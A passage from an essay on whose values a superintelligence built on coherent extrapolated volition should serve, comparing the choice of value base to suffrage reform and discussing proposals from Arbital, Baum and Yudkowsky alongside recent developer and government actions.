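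Arbital describes a safeguard that would limit whose wishes count. It would apply if, for example, 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, wanted a world in which they could own and hurt artificial minds. The AI would also extrapolate the wishes of the people who had contributed to the project, weighted by the size of each person's contribution. It would use those wishes only to approve or reject everyone else's result, not to amend it. After a rejection, the AI would start again from all living humans, but leave out any part of their wishes that would lead to disregard for other people's welfare if given unchecked power. If that result were also rejected, the AI would shut down.

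Disraeli's first bill also gave taxpayers second votes, so that people who paid more tax would have a greater say in case the majority chose badly. The fallback goes further because it excludes wishes on the basis of what they would lead to. This may well be justified, since its purpose is to prevent cruelty, but whoever defined "ignoring other people's welfare" could make the definition broad enough to exclude an opponent.

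There are also good reasons to doubt the comparison with suffrage. A company or state that built a superintelligence, unlike a party, might make the decision once and never face an election. If it needed nothing from the people in the base, it could give the AI its own values and would have no use for allies. It would also have little reason to fear resentment from people who might never gain power.

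An unelected developer could still need other people's cooperation before the AI was finished, because someone has to fund the work and governments and rival companies have to allow it. Arbital's examples include Fred, who pays for the project, and Evelyn, who decides not to oppose it. To win this cooperation, the developer might agree that the AI should serve the values of a wide group of people. Or it might choose a group that looked wide but reliably gave the answer the developer wanted. Baum compares the second possibility to the sham elections that authoritarian governments hold to appear legitimate.

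If the decision is permanent, it also matters more. The British Conservatives could recover from their defeat in 1868, but a group that lost the argument over whose values an AI serves might never get another chance. Baum imagines a country that builds a superintelligence to follow the values of everyone alive, and a rival that kills the first country's people so that only its own values remain. The case is extreme, but it shows why a permanent decision could make people more willing to fight over whose values count.

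Extrapolated wishes should also be harder to forecast than votes. In 1867 Disraeli could at least have asked election agents about the new voters' current opinions. Current opinions are a poor guide to CEV because the procedure is meant to work out how people would change their minds. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for cases where the result is unpredictable, and says the AI should leave those choices open.

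This uncertainty weakens the incentive to choose a favourable base but does not remove it. A bloc that expects to lose can gain from adding people it knows little about, as the second row of the table shows. Some forecasts may also be fairly reliable. For example, Moret is probably right that a squirrel would not want to suffer after extrapolation, though it is difficult to say what else it would want.

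### Agreeing before the answers exist

One remedy is to choose the base before anyone knows what each choice would lead to. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither would accept an AI with the other's number built in, but both might accept one that worked out the answer from evidence. Agreeing to this would be easier before the AI had produced a number. People could likewise agree now on a base that future developers would have to use, and set up checks to make sure they did.

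The scientists can agree because each expects the evidence to prove him right. People choosing a base would need either similar confidence or the ignorance described in the last row of the table. They may have neither, because anyone can already look up how many people belong to each religion or live in each country. An early agreement would probably work better for disputes nobody has thought of yet than for those with well-known sides.

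Yudkowsky once required people on the SL4 mailing list to donate to his institute before arguing about what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would produce. A $10 donation bought 48 hours of permission, and $1,000 bought permanent permission. He thought the speculation distracted people from technical work. Less of it might also have made it easier for people to agree on whose values CEV should draw on.

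A simple rule would also be harder to tailor than one with many exceptions. But an unsigned comment on the Arbital page questions whether "everyone alive, equally" is as obvious a choice as it seems. In its examples, a rich woman wants to weight people by their current influence, a woman with many children wants to count future generations, and an old-fashioned man wants to include everyone who has ever lived. Each woman's rule would clearly benefit her.

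The comment also argues that equal weight is an odd way to prevent conflict, because it takes influence away from researchers, investors and regulators, who are well placed to obstruct a project. This is a serious objection to the claim that everyone would settle on equal weight. It is a weaker objection to the claim that equal weight is fair, since existing electorates also lost influence when they extended the vote.

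Another remedy is to limit how many designs the programmers can try. Yudkowsky says that searching workable designs for one that especially suited him would be "gerrymandering". He would allow about three attempts. Choosing among three results gives a designer about 1.6 bits of control over the future, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. Sixteen attempts would give four bits, which he considers far too many.

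He would also let programmers turn the AI off but not steer it. One person, the Last Judge, might look at the predicted result and answer only yes or no. This protects against a disastrous mistake, but it also gives that person a forecast, and an early agreement is supposed to be made without one. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks look at the result and reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle.

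Baum proposes a separate ethical standard for judging changes to whose values count. By such a standard, women's suffrage could be an improvement even though it changed election results. He also suggests an AI that mainly tries to increase well-being and follows society's wishes only where doing so would not reduce well-being much. Such a rule would leave less to gain from changing whose values count, but someone would still have to choose the standard, and Baum acknowledges that designers can manipulate any ethical framework.

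### What developers and governments do now

Baum wrote in 2024 that AI systems that combine the values of a whole society were uncommon and mainly used in research. But Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, find that methods for giving AI human values often combine people's views implicitly. For example, if a company trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, the company's choice of raters helps decide whose values the model learns.

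Some developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. It compared their answers with its own written rules and changed some of the rules. The participants had less power than voters, because OpenAI chose whom to ask and which suggestions to accept. A company could use such a survey to collect opinions it already agreed with, but this survey is not evidence that OpenAI chose people for their expected answers.

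Governments have argued more about what models say than about whose values should shape them. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order requiring US federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It cited diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not promote. The order had an obvious political purpose, but it used the government's buying power to influence the models' answers and did not add or remove anyone from the group whose values the models serve.

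Neither example shows a developer or government including people because it expected their support. The claim that designers would choose whose values an AI serves for that reason is therefore an inference from the suffrage cases. Baum does not test this claim either, since his evidence of manipulation comes from human politics, including gerrymandering and voter suppression.

If Anyone Builds It argues that the question of whose values to use is moot for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI particular goals. It also warns that treating a superintelligence as a prize could start a race to build one. But designers who wrongly believed they could control an AI's goals would have the same reason to choose a favourable base as designers who could. The best evidence that they had chosen one for that reason would be a private forecast like Bismarck's letter about the peasants.
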